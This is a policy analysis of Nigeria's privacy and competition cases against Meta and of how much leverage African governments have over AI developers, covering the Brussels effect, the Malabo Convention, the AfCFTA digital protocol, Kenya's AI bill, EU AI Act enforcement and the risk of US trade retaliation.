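The largest case began with a new privacy policy that WhatsApp sent to users in May 2021. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) argued that WhatsApp gave Nigerians no way to opt out, according to TechCabal's *FCCPC probe found WhatsApp threatened to delete user accounts, collected excessive data*. The commission also accused Meta of treating Nigerians worse than users in other countries. In its *Investigative Report* (2024), the FCCPC examined whether WhatsApp was dominant in its market and had abused that position. Dominance mattered because people can't easily refuse a company's terms when nearly everyone they know uses its service.

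The investigation lasted 38 months. Meta proposed changes in April 2024, but the commission judged them inadequate and in July imposed a $220m penalty and orders about Meta's conduct, according to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024). Meta appealed to the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal and lost on nearly every point. On 25 April 2025, the tribunal rejected Meta's claims that the commission had denied it a fair hearing and had no power over data protection, according to a summary by FCCPC (2025). The tribunal added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation and set aside one of the commission's orders for lack of a legal basis. It also told Meta to restore users' control over how the company shares their data, and to submit a letter of compliance by 1 July, according to Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal*.

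The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) had worked on that investigation and also brought its own case. In February 2025 it found that Meta had not obtained proper consent for behavioural advertising, which selects adverts by tracking what people do online. It demanded $32.8m and told Meta to stop sending Nigerians' data abroad without its approval. Meta sued, and a judge refused to suspend the orders while the case continued. On 3 October, when the court was due to rule, the two sides said they were close to a settlement. They signed one on 30 October, and the court adopted it four days later.

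The third regulator, the Advertising Regulatory Council of Nigeria (ARCON), demanded 60 billion naira ($37.5m) from Meta's Nigerian subsidiary because Facebook and Instagram had shown adverts that the council had not approved. A Federal High Court judge cancelled the demand on 18 June 2026, according to TVC News' *Lagos Court Nullifies ARCON's N60Bn Fine On Facebook Nigeria* (2026). He held that ARCON could not impose such a fine without a criminal conviction and that it had given the company no chance to respond. He also found no adequate evidence that the subsidiary owned, operated or controlled either platform. One of the president's aides publicly defended the judgment, as allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026) reports, so the Nigerian state was not united against Meta.

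### What Meta paid and what it changed

Nigerian users won a fourth case, a class action that a non-profit group and five individuals brought in Lagos. The table shows the status of all four cases in late 2026.

| Case | Sum | Latest known position | Conduct ordered or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCCPC | $220m, plus $35,000 in costs | Meta was negotiating a settlement in September 2026 | Restore users' control over data sharing |
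| NDPC | $32.8m | Written off, though Meta paid the regulator's lawyers | "Best endeavours" to improve data protection |
| ARCON | $37.5m | Cancelled by the court | None |
| Lagos class action | $100,000, plus 1 million naira in costs | Meta has appealed | Stop treating acceptance of general terms as consent to behavioural advertising |

Nigeria had therefore lost or abandoned about $70m of the $290m. Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reports talks over the remaining $220m, so Meta had presumably not paid it in full.

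Besides the fine, the NDPC gave up specific orders it had made about Meta's use of data. *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026), a report from the newspaper Premium Times, compares certified copies of the settlement with the original orders. The regulator had told Meta to obtain "express, specific and unambiguous consent" for behavioural advertising, to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and democracy, and to stop collecting data about people who don't use its services. In the settlement, Meta promised only to rely on "an appropriate lawful basis", to follow the law on impact assessments and to have safeguards for data transfers abroad, all of which Nigerian law already required. The NDPC also promised not to bring new proceedings over the same matters.

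The Nigerian lawyer Olumide Babalola, who also obtained a certified copy of the terms, found no payment to the regulator in them, although PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* gives the impression that Meta paid the full amount. He suggests that this is the first time Meta has challenged a fine and paid nothing. That comparison is a little unfair to Nigeria, because Meta has also appealed against its largest European privacy fines, and such appeals can delay payment for years. The regulator might also have lost in court. Meta claimed that the NDPC had denied it a fair hearing, and a similar argument later helped to defeat ARCON, although it had failed against the FCCPC.

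The NDPC's spokesman, Itunu Dosekun, defended the settlement as a way to correct breaches without harming business, and pointed to privacy campaigns on Meta's platforms. The NDPC has since launched a programme, Meta-Supported Initiatives for Data Protection, according to Telecompaper's *Nigerian Data Protection Commission starts scheme to check Meta privacy safeguarding*. The privacy campaigns may teach some users about their rights, but Meta can run them without changing how it targets adverts. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer quoted by allAfrica, saw no strong evidence that Meta treated Nigerians' data differently. He attributed its privacy notices and consent options to a global system built largely for stricter regulators, such as Europe's.

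The Lagos class action may change more than the settlement did. The settlement bound the regulator but not users, whom Babalola had feared it would leave without redress. According to Legal 500's *Lagos State High Court Awards Usd 100,000 In Damages Against Meta* (2026), a Lagos State High Court judge found on 25 September 2026 that Meta had unlawfully profiled and monitored the applicants. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he held that a contract with users gave Meta no legal basis for profiling them, and gave the company eight weeks to comply. The $100,000 in damages is trivial for a company that took in about $164bn in 2024. But if the ruling survives the appeal, Meta may have to ask Nigerians for the explicit consent that the NDPC stopped demanding.

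### Why Meta stayed and Nigeria compromised

After losing at the tribunal, Meta told an appeal court that it "may be forced to effectively shut down the Facebook and Instagram services in Nigeria" because of the risk of enforcement. Dawn's *Facebook could be shut in Nigeria, Meta warns* quotes the filing. Meta did not mention WhatsApp in this warning, although the $220m case was mainly about that service. WhatsApp had hinted at leaving in 2024, when the FCCPC called any such claim a strategic move to influence public opinion (Nairametrics, 2024). The commission responded similarly in 2025 and added that leaving would not free Meta from its obligations.

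The FCCPC was right to doubt Meta's threat to leave Nigeria. All three services were still running two months after the June 2025 payment deadline, and neither side would say whether Meta had paid, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025).

Meta does not publish its Nigerian revenue, but a rough estimate shows why it would want to stay. In 2023 it earned more than $10 per Facebook user in the region that covers Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Nigeria is poorer than the average for that region, so suppose Meta earned only $3 a year from each of the 60 million Nigerians whose data the NDPC said it processed. Its revenue would be $180m and, at a profit margin of 40%, its profit would be $72m. The three penalties would then equal four years of Nigerian profit, which makes leaving look almost reasonable. But Meta would also lose every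 later year's profit. If profits grew by 5% a year and Meta discounted future income at 10%, the business would be worth

$$\frac{\$72\text{m}}{0.10 - 0.05} = \$1.44\text{bn}$$

This is about five times the penalties. On the same assumptions, leaving would be cheaper than paying them only if Meta earned less than about 60 cents a year from each user.

Meta also had to consider that fewer people might agree to targeted advertising if it asked them clearly, and that other regulators might copy a successful penalty. These were good reasons to fight the orders in court, but neither was strong enough to make Meta abandon a country that Semafor's *Meta to settle data protection lawsuit with Nigeria* (2025) describes as one of the company's most important markets.

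A shutdown would have hurt Nigerians quickly. The country had over 51 million WhatsApp users at the end of 2023, according to a minister quoted in TRT World's *Nigeria slaps Meta with $220M fine over 'multiple' data violations*. Many small businesses also find customers on Facebook and Instagram, and a dressmaker who opens an account on another app can't take those customers with her. ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria’s users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), a joint statement with African digital rights groups, urged the authorities to stand firm and warned that a withdrawal would be a direct attack on freedom of expression and access to information.

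Nigeria had some experience of such losses from June 2021, when the government blocked Twitter for seven months after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. NetBlocks, which monitors internet shutdowns, estimated the cost at $250,600 an hour, or about $6m a day. At that rate, seven weeks without Facebook and Instagram would cost Nigeria more than it could collect from all three penalties. The estimate is crude, since people get round blocks and sales move elsewhere, but more Nigerians trade on Meta's platforms than on Twitter. The losses would also have fallen on traders, while the state would have received any money from the fines.

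The same figures weakened Nigeria's threat. A regulator that can't collect a fine may ask the government to block the service, but that would cause the shutdown the government wanted to avoid. Seizing assets is also difficult if a court finds that the local subsidiary doesn't control the platforms. *Meta's Nigerian future in doubt after $280m fines* (African Business, 2025) predicted that both sides' interests would lead to a compromise, and the dispute with the NDPC did end in one.

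Meta has carried out smaller threats elsewhere. It blocked news on Facebook in Australia for about a week in 2021 and began blocking news in Canada in 2023, because both countries wanted it to pay publishers. Removing news cost Meta much less than leaving either country would have, so governments should take a threat to remove one feature more seriously than a threat to leave.

Market access has one advantage over minerals as a source of bargaining power, because neighbours can't undercut a country that withholds access. If Meta loses Nigerian users, it can't replace them with Ghanaians, because it already serves Ghana. Nigeria can therefore act alone, although it would have more bargaining power if other African regulators made the same demand.

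### Whether AI developers have as much to lose

Meta sells adverts, so almost every user brings in some money. Frontier AI developers earn most of their revenue from subscribers and businesses, and they pay for the computing power used to answer free users. A developer that lost a million free users in Lagos might save money in the short term. OpenAI began testing adverts in its chatbot ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. Adverts could eventually make free users profitable, but advertisers usually pay much less to reach people with low incomes.

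Few Nigerians can afford a full-price subscription. At $20 a month it costs $240 a year, which is about a fifth of Nigeria's GDP per person but about 0.5% of the EU's. The table below uses rounded international estimates for 2025, and its last row assumes that spending on AI is proportional to GDP.

| | Nigeria | Africa | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 235 million | 1.5 billion | 450 million |
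| Internet users | About 100 million | About 550 million | About 420 million |
| GDP | $0.29tn | $2.9tn | $21tn |
| Share of world GDP | 0.24% | 2.5% | 18% |
| Share of each $10bn in AI revenue | $24m | $250m | $1.8bn |

Africa already has more internet users than the EU, but the EU's economy is about seven times as large. The true revenue gap is probably wider than the table suggests, since poor households spend most of their income on food, housing and transport.

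Africa looks more important when measured by use than by income. In a 2025 survey summarised by DataReportal, 42% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the previous month, the highest share of any country covered. This figure may be too high, because online surveys tend to reach younger, better-connected people. Anthropic found in its *Economic Index* of September 2025 that Nigerians used its Claude models only about a fifth as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict. That is roughly 0.5% of worldwide use, which is still about twice Nigeria's share of world GDP.

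A developer with $10bn in revenue might thus risk losing $24m a year in Nigeria. It could accept a demand for safety tests in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, which would probably cost far less. But it would not delay a model worldwide for a month to protect even the $250m a year it would earn from the whole of Africa if the delay cost 5% of its annual sales, or $500m.

#### The value of future users

African governments can reasonably reply that today's revenue understates what their markets will be worth. The UN expects the continent to have about 2.5 billion people by 2050, around a quarter of the world's population. Mobile data use in Africa is growing by roughly 40% a year, almost twice the global rate, according to TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset*. Companies are already competing for these users. In 2025 Google offered university students in several African countries, including Nigeria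 and Kenya, a free year of its paid AI plan. Few students would have paid the full price, so Google probably hoped they would keep using its products once they had jobs.

However, a company gives much less weight to distant profits. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of profit in 2050 is worth about 10 cents in 2026. A developer can also leave a country and come back when incomes are higher, because people can switch chatbots more easily than they can move all their contacts to another messaging app. Future users will give African governments more leverage if chatbots become harder to leave, for example because they store years of a customer's work or businesses build their systems around them. A developer that waited too long could then lose the market to a competitor.

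Easy switching also makes a government's threat more believable. If Nigeria blocked one chatbot, its people could use another, whereas blocking WhatsApp would disrupt millions of conversations and sales. Nigeria could therefore penalise an AI developer more readily than it could penalise Meta, though the developer would have less to lose. The FCCPC might also find competition law harder to use, since it would have trouble proving that a chatbot with several strong rivals was dominant.

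Italy has shown that a data regulator can change an AI developer's conduct without relying on dominance. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to its use of their data for training. The NDPC could try something similar, but OpenAI had more reason to satisfy Italy because other EU regulators could have followed the Italian order under the same privacy law, putting a far larger market at risk.

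### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta also decides which AI services can reach Africans through WhatsApp. Since 15 January 2026 its terms have barred companies from using WhatsApp's business tools to distribute general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, though Meta's own assistant remains in the app. A shop can still use AI to answer questions about its orders. The restriction matters in Africa because many people there communicate mostly on WhatsApp, and some mobile packages make it cheaper to use than the rest of the internet.

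Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and Meta exempted users with Italian and Brazilian phone numbers. Brazil's economy is smaller than Africa's as a whole, but a single authority can act for all of it. Such an order may do little for other countries, because Meta can identify users by country code and keep the ban everywhere else. Nigeria could seek an exemption for its own numbers and would have a good chance of enforcing it, because letting in a few rival chatbots would cost Meta much less than leaving the country.

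A South African case provides a precedent for such an order. GovChat ran a chatbot through which people could contact public bodies and apply for social grants. In 2020 WhatsApp tried to remove GovChat, saying it had broken the terms of use. GovChat complained, and in March 2021 South Africa's Competition Tribunal temporarily barred Meta, then called Facebook, from removing it. A year later the Competition Commission referred the case to the tribunal for prosecution and asked for the maximum penalty, 10% of turnover. The commission argued that Meta had abused its dominance by restricting GovChat's access to WhatsApp and GovChat's use of data.

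The tribunal kept GovChat's service available while the dispute continued, which helped GovChat more than a fine several years later would have. GovChat was not a frontier model, and the tribunal didn't examine AI safety, but African regulators could use similar interim orders to protect local AI companies that depend on WhatsApp. They could also set conditions for the chatbots they let in, such as a report on how well each one refuses dangerous requests in local languages.

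The same commission had mixed results when it sought money from Google for South African news publishers. In February 2025 it provisionally proposed that Google pay them 300 to 500 million rand a year, and suggested a levy if the company refused. The inquiry also covered AI chatbots' use of news. In its final report that November, the commission secured a package worth 688 million rand (about $40m) over five years, or about 138 million rand a year, less than half the minimum it had first proposed. Still, Google agreed to a specific sum, whereas Meta's settlement with the NDPC included no payment except legal fees.

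### When developers withhold a model

AI developers can withhold their services from a country, as Meta threatened to do in Nigeria, and they usually have less to lose by doing so. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, where people had to wait about a year. Their governments had little to bargain with because OpenAI had no business there to lose.

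Strict regulation can also delay a launch. Meta released its AI assistant in Nigeria, South Africa and several other African countries in April 2024, but not in the EU until March 2025, after a dispute with European regulators over its use of people's posts for training. An African country with similar rules might wait longer than the EU did, because Meta would give up less revenue by staying away. African officials who want new technology quickly therefore have a reason to keep their rules light, in addition to the risk of American trade retaliation.

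Companies can also withhold infrastructure. Microsoft and G42 announced a $1bn data centre in Kenya in 2024, but the project is on hold. They had asked the government to commit to paying for capacity every year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Silicon Canals. President William Ruto said powering the site would have meant switching off half the country. Kenya avoided a commitment it might not have been able to afford, but it must wait for the computing power, while Microsoft can build elsewhere.

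In 2026, developers offered some models to selected organisations first, including their strongest cyber-capable ones. These models can find flaws in software, which helps defenders repair systems and attackers break into them. An African bank benefits indirectly when an American company repairs an operating system they both use. But the bank still has to install the repair, and nobody outside it is likely to check the software its own staff wrote. If criminals obtain a comparable model before the bank does, its customers could lose money because of a California developer's decision about who gets access first.

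African central banks and cybersecurity agencies could ask for access through cloud suppliers, and Kenya could raise the matter in the network of AI safety institutes. They would probably do better by offering to share information, for example about attacks on mobile payments, with which African banks and phone companies have unusual experience, than by threatening a penalty. A penalty would be hard to justify in law, because a developer that has not sold a model in Nigeria may not have broken any Nigerian rule. The FCCPC could act against Meta only because Meta was already serving Nigerians.

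A government that wants both access to these models and strict safety rules has to decide which matters more. Developers restrict the models partly because wider access would make misuse more likely, and supporters of AI safety usually ask for this kind of caution. An African regulator could accept the restriction and still demand a say in who qualifies for access. For instance, it could propose that developers judge an African central bank's security by the same published criteria they use for an American bank. Developers could agree to that without releasing the model to the public, but they would have to explain how they choose who gets access.

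## Whether African AI law could bind foreign developers as EU law does

Nigeria's regulators wanted Meta to treat Nigerians better. EU regulators often change products outside the EU as well, because many companies that adapt a product to EU law then sell the same version everywhere else. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) named this process and argued that the EU can export its rules without other governments' cooperation. If African laws worked the same way, an African government could influence how developers build models for the whole world by regulating its own market.

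### Why companies extend one market's rules to the rest

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction has to meet:

- a consumer market so large and uniform that companies can't afford to leave it
- regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to enforce rules
- the political will to make those rules strict
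- targets that can't move away, as consumers can't but capital can
- products that are too costly to vary by region

The last condition explains why some companies follow EU rules worldwide and others don't. A company may find it technically difficult to separate its European service from the rest, or cheaper to run a single production line. It may also fear that visibly treating other customers worse than European ones would damage its reputation.

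Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the first draft of the EU's AI Act. They divided the company's choice into two decisions. It first decides whether to stay in the regulated market, and then whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. It will sell one version everywhere if

$$P_{\text{same}} > P_{\text{separate}} - M$$

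Here $P_{\text{same}}$ is its profit outside the regulated market from the compliant version, $P_{\text{separate}}$ is its profit there from a separate version, and $M$ is the cost of maintaining two versions. For AI, $M$ depends on how early in development the versions have to diverge. A developer can easily add a warning label for one country at the end, but changing the training data may require a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought that developers of foundation models, which other companies build products on, might meet some EU requirements by default.

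This reasoning has an awkward consequence for small markets, which an example with invented costs can illustrate. Suppose a developer has $10bn in revenue, divided among countries in proportion to GDP, and keeps 20% as profit. One country's new rule costs $10m a year to follow. A separate version for that country costs another $5m, and applying the rule everywhere else would reduce profits by $50m.

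| Market that adopts the rule | Yearly profit there | If a separate version is possible | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $4.8m | Developer leaves | Developer leaves |
| All of Africa | $50m | Developer stays and makes an African version | Developer leaves |
| European Union | $360m | Developer stays and makes an EU version | Developer stays and complies worldwide |

A developer that can't make a separate version follows the EU's rule worldwide, but leaves Africa rather than follow an African rule. In this example, a united Africa could still win protection for its own users. To change the product worldwide, it would have to ask for something that costs developers very little elsewhere.

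### Africa and the five conditions

Africa's market is much smaller than the EU's, at about 2.5% of world GDP compared with 18%. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026) puts the continent's digital economy at about $180bn and projects $712bn by 2050. That implies growth of roughly 6% a year, which is healthy but too slow to create a market comparable to the EU's any time soon. A company that wants to trade digitally across the continent also faces 54 different regulatory environments, according to Brookings' *Realizing Africa’s digital trade potential under the AfCFTA*.

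Regulatory capacity is a problem too. *The AI Scramble* (Gichana, 2026) cites a report by Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan organisation, which found that many African data regulators have small budgets and little technical capacity. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Bradford links regulatory capacity to GDP per person, partly because richer consumers care more about protection, and in 2021 she thought China was still too poor to rival the EU. GDP per person is about $1,900 in Africa, $13,000 in China and $47,000 in the EU. Still, Nigeria's competition commission successfully defended its Meta case before a tribunal, so a poor country can build a capable regulator if it concentrates on a few cases.

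African governments have some will to regulate strictly. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, points out that laws in countries such as Uganda, Kenya and Malawi cover automated decisions more explicitly than American law does. But a rule can only change a company's conduct abroad if it is stricter than the rules the company already follows. An African law that matched the EU's would require nothing new of a developer that already complied in Europe. A requirement to run safety tests in African languages would be new, since the EU doesn't have one.

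Africa meets the fourth condition only in part. Kenyan users won't move abroad because a rule makes chatbots worse, but a developer can decline to serve them. Siegmann and Anderljung add that demand must withstand any rise in price or loss of quality that the rule causes. The European Commission estimated that its draft would add 6 to 10% to investment in high-risk systems, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Many European businesses could afford a price increase of that size, but in countries where few people can afford a subscription at all, a developer could lose much of its paid market.

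The Grok scandal of January 2026 showed how easily developers can vary some features by region. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were making sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California also pressed the company to act. xAI's social network, X, then stopped all users from editing photographs of real people in this way through Grok's account on the site, but it blocked the generation of certain other images only where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after receiving assurances. Neither is a rich market, so African governments could plausibly use the same tactic against a specific harm, especially if others objected at the same time, though a developer could still keep part of the change local.

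Rules on training, security and release matter most for frontier safety. They are also the most likely to make a developer leave a small market, because complying with them in only one region is much harder.

### The Malabo Convention

African governments have already tried to create a common digital law. In June 2014 the AU adopted a convention on cyber security and personal data protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. The convention needed 15 ratifications to take effect. Mauritania ratified it fifteenth, on 9 May 2023, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023), and it entered into force the following month, nine years after its adoption. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it applied in every member state two years later. EU regulations take effect without separate ratification by each country, but African governments have not given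 the AU the power to make law this way.

Sixteen states had ratified the Malabo Convention by July 2024, according to a list published by the African Union (2024). Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified it, and Kenya, Egypt and Ethiopia had done neither. The parties included Ghana, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, but all 16 together produced only about a sixth of Africa's GDP, or 0.4% of the world's. *The Malabo Convention*, a campaign page by the Youth Democracy Cohort, lists 20 ratifications as of 2026. Even if that number is right, nearly two-thirds of AU members have not ratified the convention.

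The convention (African Union, 2014) requires each party to create an independent data protection authority and give it enough staff and money. The authority can audit companies, fine them, block their use of data and authorise transfers abroad. But the convention doesn't set the size of the fines, and no AU body can fine a company if a national authority fails to act.

The convention's reach over foreign developers is uncertain. One clause covers data processing "undertaken in the territory of a State Party". Another covers any processing by a company or a government and mentions no territory, so a regulator could argue for a wider reading. The GDPR is much clearer, since it applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. If a developer copied Ghanaians' public posts onto servers in Texas and trained a model on them, a Ghanaian regulator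 relying on the convention would probably have to argue at length that it had jurisdiction before it could address privacy.

The convention also predates large language models and doesn't require companies to make their algorithms transparent. Diallo, in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, argues that the AU needs to keep updating it. An amendment requiring AI developers to disclose information would have to go back to governments, some of which took ten years just to sign the original.

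Africa's best-known enforcement actions have relied on national law. Nigeria penalised Meta without having ratified the convention. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court gave the company behind Worldcoin, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, seven days to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. The data protection commissioner was to supervise the deletion. The order protected people in Kenya, and the company could comply without changing its business elsewhere. The convention has so far been useful mainly as a model for national laws, which matter more to a foreign company than the number of ratifications.

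### The continental protocol on digital trade

The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) covers nearly the whole continent, and its digital protocol could make Africa's market more uniform, which would help with Bradford's first condition. AU leaders adopted the protocol in February 2024, but it needs 22 ratifications to take effect, according to Biometric Update's *AU protocol on digital trade expected to boost DPI in Africa*. Creamer Media's *AfCFTA shifts from treaty architecture to operational trade system amid persistent frictions* (2026) treated it as not yet in force in May 2026. Trade ministers were still urging governments to ratify it that summer, according to the University of Cape Town's *Policy, Progress and the People behind the AfCFTA* (2026).

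The African Union's *Protocol to the Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area* places its duties on states, not on AI developers. Governments must protect personal data, prohibit deceptive online business practices and allow most data to cross borders within the bloc. They also agree to develop frameworks for the "ethical, trusted, safe, and responsible" use of emerging technologies, with the details left to an annex. They have five years after the protocol takes effect to align their laws with it, so if it took effect in 2027, some countries could wait until 2032.

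One provision might protect a foreign developer. A member state may not demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling software owned by "a person of another State Party". That term can include a company with substantial operations in a member state. An American developer with a large office in Nairobi might therefore invoke the rule against South Africa, but one with no African operations couldn't. Regulators could still demand the code for a specific investigation or audit, and the rule doesn't mention model weights or training data. It probably wouldn't stop a careful regulator, though companies could litigate over it.

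The protocol also excludes government procurement. African governments could therefore ratify it and still have no common conditions for the AI systems they buy.

### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

A national law could take effect sooner than either continental agreement. Senator Karen Nyamu's AI bill, published on 19 February 2026, had its first reading in the Kenyan Senate on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). It was still not law in June, and Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* says it must also go through the National Assembly because it affects county governments.

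Kenya's AI bill borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and would ban those in the highest. A new AI Commissioner could inspect systems, obtain training data and keep a public register of high-risk systems. Providers of high-risk systems would have to assess the systems' risks and keep data inputs and outputs for five years, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*.

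Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, including AI authority governance was introduced to Senate* records that the bill applies to providers, deployers and users of AI. OpenAI or Anthropic would probably count as a provider if it sells a chatbot in Kenya. But the strictest duties depend on whether a system counts as high-risk, and the bill leaves that to later regulations, according to Oraro & Company Advocates' *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. Kenyan officials could define the category broadly enough to include general-purpose models, or limit it to uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis. If they limit it this way, a Kenyan hospital might have more duties than the foreign developer whose model it uses.

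Even with a broad definition, the Commissioner could not search an office in San Francisco. She could restrict the service in Kenya or pursue any local subsidiary. The maximum fine is 5 million shillings, which AlgeriaTech converts to about $38,000. A frontier developer fined that amount every day for a year would pay less than $14m. HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) also mentions a percentage of annual turnover, but the other accounts give only the fixed sum. Kenya's existing data protection law uses such a percentage only to lower the fine for companies with low turnover, never to raise it above 5 million shillings.

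The duty to keep inputs and outputs could matter more. If it applied to a general chatbot, the developer might have to store millions of private conversations for five years, which would be expensive and bad for users' privacy. It could store only Kenyan accounts' conversations, or withdraw from Kenya. Either way, the rule would not make its models safer for people elsewhere.

The bill also includes prison terms, which could worry a company with employees in Nairobi more than the fines would. But the prison terms could equally lead the company to serve Kenya from abroad, where the Commissioner would have less power over it.

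### Sidney's "governance without power"

Arthur Sidney's article in Tech Policy Press explains this pattern well. He argues that data protection laws and procurement rules already govern many uses of AI in Africa, contrary to the common view that African governments are late to regulate it. He warns of "governance without power", where countries have well-written rules that foreign companies can ignore. He defines power as the ability to make rules bind through things that suppliers need or fear, such as market access, government contracts, control of data and infrastructure, audits and penalties.

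Sidney doesn't recommend a single law for the continent because countries have different strengths. Egypt, for instance, has strong central coordination, while Morocco keeps its data law close to Europe's to serve European markets. He wants governments to agree on minimum rules for data and automated decisions, write them into their purchasing contracts, and pay for the capacity to audit suppliers and enforce the terms.

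The minimum rules alone wouldn't add much, as the Malabo Convention shows. Procurement is more promising because a government can switch suppliers without proving that one broke the law. If governments bought a fifth of the AI sold in Africa, they would account for about $50m of every $10bn in developers' revenue. That could be enough to obtain test reports, incident notices and some work on local languages. A few large buyers could start without waiting for the rest of the continent.

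Audit capacity could give African states some influence over developers even without contracts. Testers can ask a publicly available model dangerous questions in Hausa and record its answers without a warrant, though a developer could close their accounts if its terms forbid such tests. Thirty testers paid $100,000 each would cost $3m a year, or $150,000 for each of 20 participating countries, plus computing. The testers could publish their results or pass them through Kenya to the international network of AI safety institutes. A developer might fix a serious weakness to avoid embarrassment, and European and American regulators could use the findings.

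African data regulators could organise this through a network they already have. The Gambia joined it in 2026, gaining voting rights and access to shared expertise (Jatta, *Gambia’s Information Commission joins African data protection network*). Its members would need AI specialists, though, and would have to decide who pays them.

### What the EU has enforced so far

The EU meets Bradford's conditions better than any other jurisdiction, so its record with frontier developers suggests how much a market-based rule can achieve at present. The duties it places on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those with the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model weights from theft.

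The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $10bn in revenue, 3% is $300m, almost 8,000 times Kenya's proposed maximum fine. No EU fine appears to have become public in the first months of enforcement. EU investigations often take years, and companies may change their conduct to avoid one, so the absence of public fines doesn't mean that the powers have failed.

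In 2025, before the Commission could fine developers for breaking the rules, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed a code of practice that gives them a recognised way to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to write down how they assess severe risks, and they generally do so once for a model they sell worldwide. This looks like a Brussels effect, but it is hard to tell how much of their conduct is due to the EU, because several of them had already published such documents voluntarily and California passed a similar requirement in September 2025.

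The EU has acted sooner under other laws. In December 2025 it fined X €120m for breaking its rules on online platforms, and in January it opened an investigation into Grok under the same law. But it has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay is part of an "omnibus" reform, which Gichana described when it was still a proposal as a sign that some duties had proved more onerous than expected. If the EU needs more time to apply its own rules, an African regulator with a fraction of its staff should probably begin with very few rules.

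### American retaliation

An African government also has to consider how the United States might respond. In February 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to consider tariffs against countries that tax or fine American technology companies in ways he regards as unfair. That August he threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. After the EU fined X, the State Department barred a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship.

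American threats have already changed foreign laws. Canada was about to collect a tax on large digital companies in June 2025 when Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada withdrew the tax two days later. Trade agreements can also keep governments from adopting such rules. In October 2025 Malaysia promised the United States not to adopt digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and to consult Washington before signing digital trade agreements that might threaten essential American interests. An African government that wanted lower tariffs could face similar terms.

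In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the president's tariffs, including the 30% tariff on South Africa, did not authorise them. But Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 still lets the US government impose tariffs on a country whose practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. It has to investigate and consult first, which gives the other country time to argue its case or back down.

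How much a country could lose varies enormously. The figures below are rounded and use 2024 trade.

| Country | Goods exports to the United States | Share of GDP | Main exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | $14.7bn | 4% | Platinum, cars, fruit |
| Nigeria | $5.7bn | 2% | Oil |
| Kenya | $0.7bn | 0.6% | Clothing, coffee, nuts |
| Lesotho | $0.2bn | 10% | Clothing, diamonds |

Nigeria can sell its oil elsewhere, so it has less to fear than the table suggests. Kenya's total looks small, but clothing factories that sell to the United States employ tens of thousands of people in Kenya. A tariff that cut Kenya's exports to the United States by a fifth would reduce its sales by about $150m a year. American shops could buy their shirts from Bangladesh or Vietnam instead, so the tariff would cost the United States almost nothing and the threat would be credible.

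Many African exports also enter the United States duty-free under the African Growth and Opportunity Act. Congress let the programme lapse in September 2025, then renewed it in February 2026, but only until the end of the year. The president can remove a country that doesn't reduce barriers to American trade and investment. The programme's uncertain future may weaken this leverage, since exporters may already be looking for other customers. But a government asking Congress for another renewal still has good reason to avoid a dispute with American AI companies.

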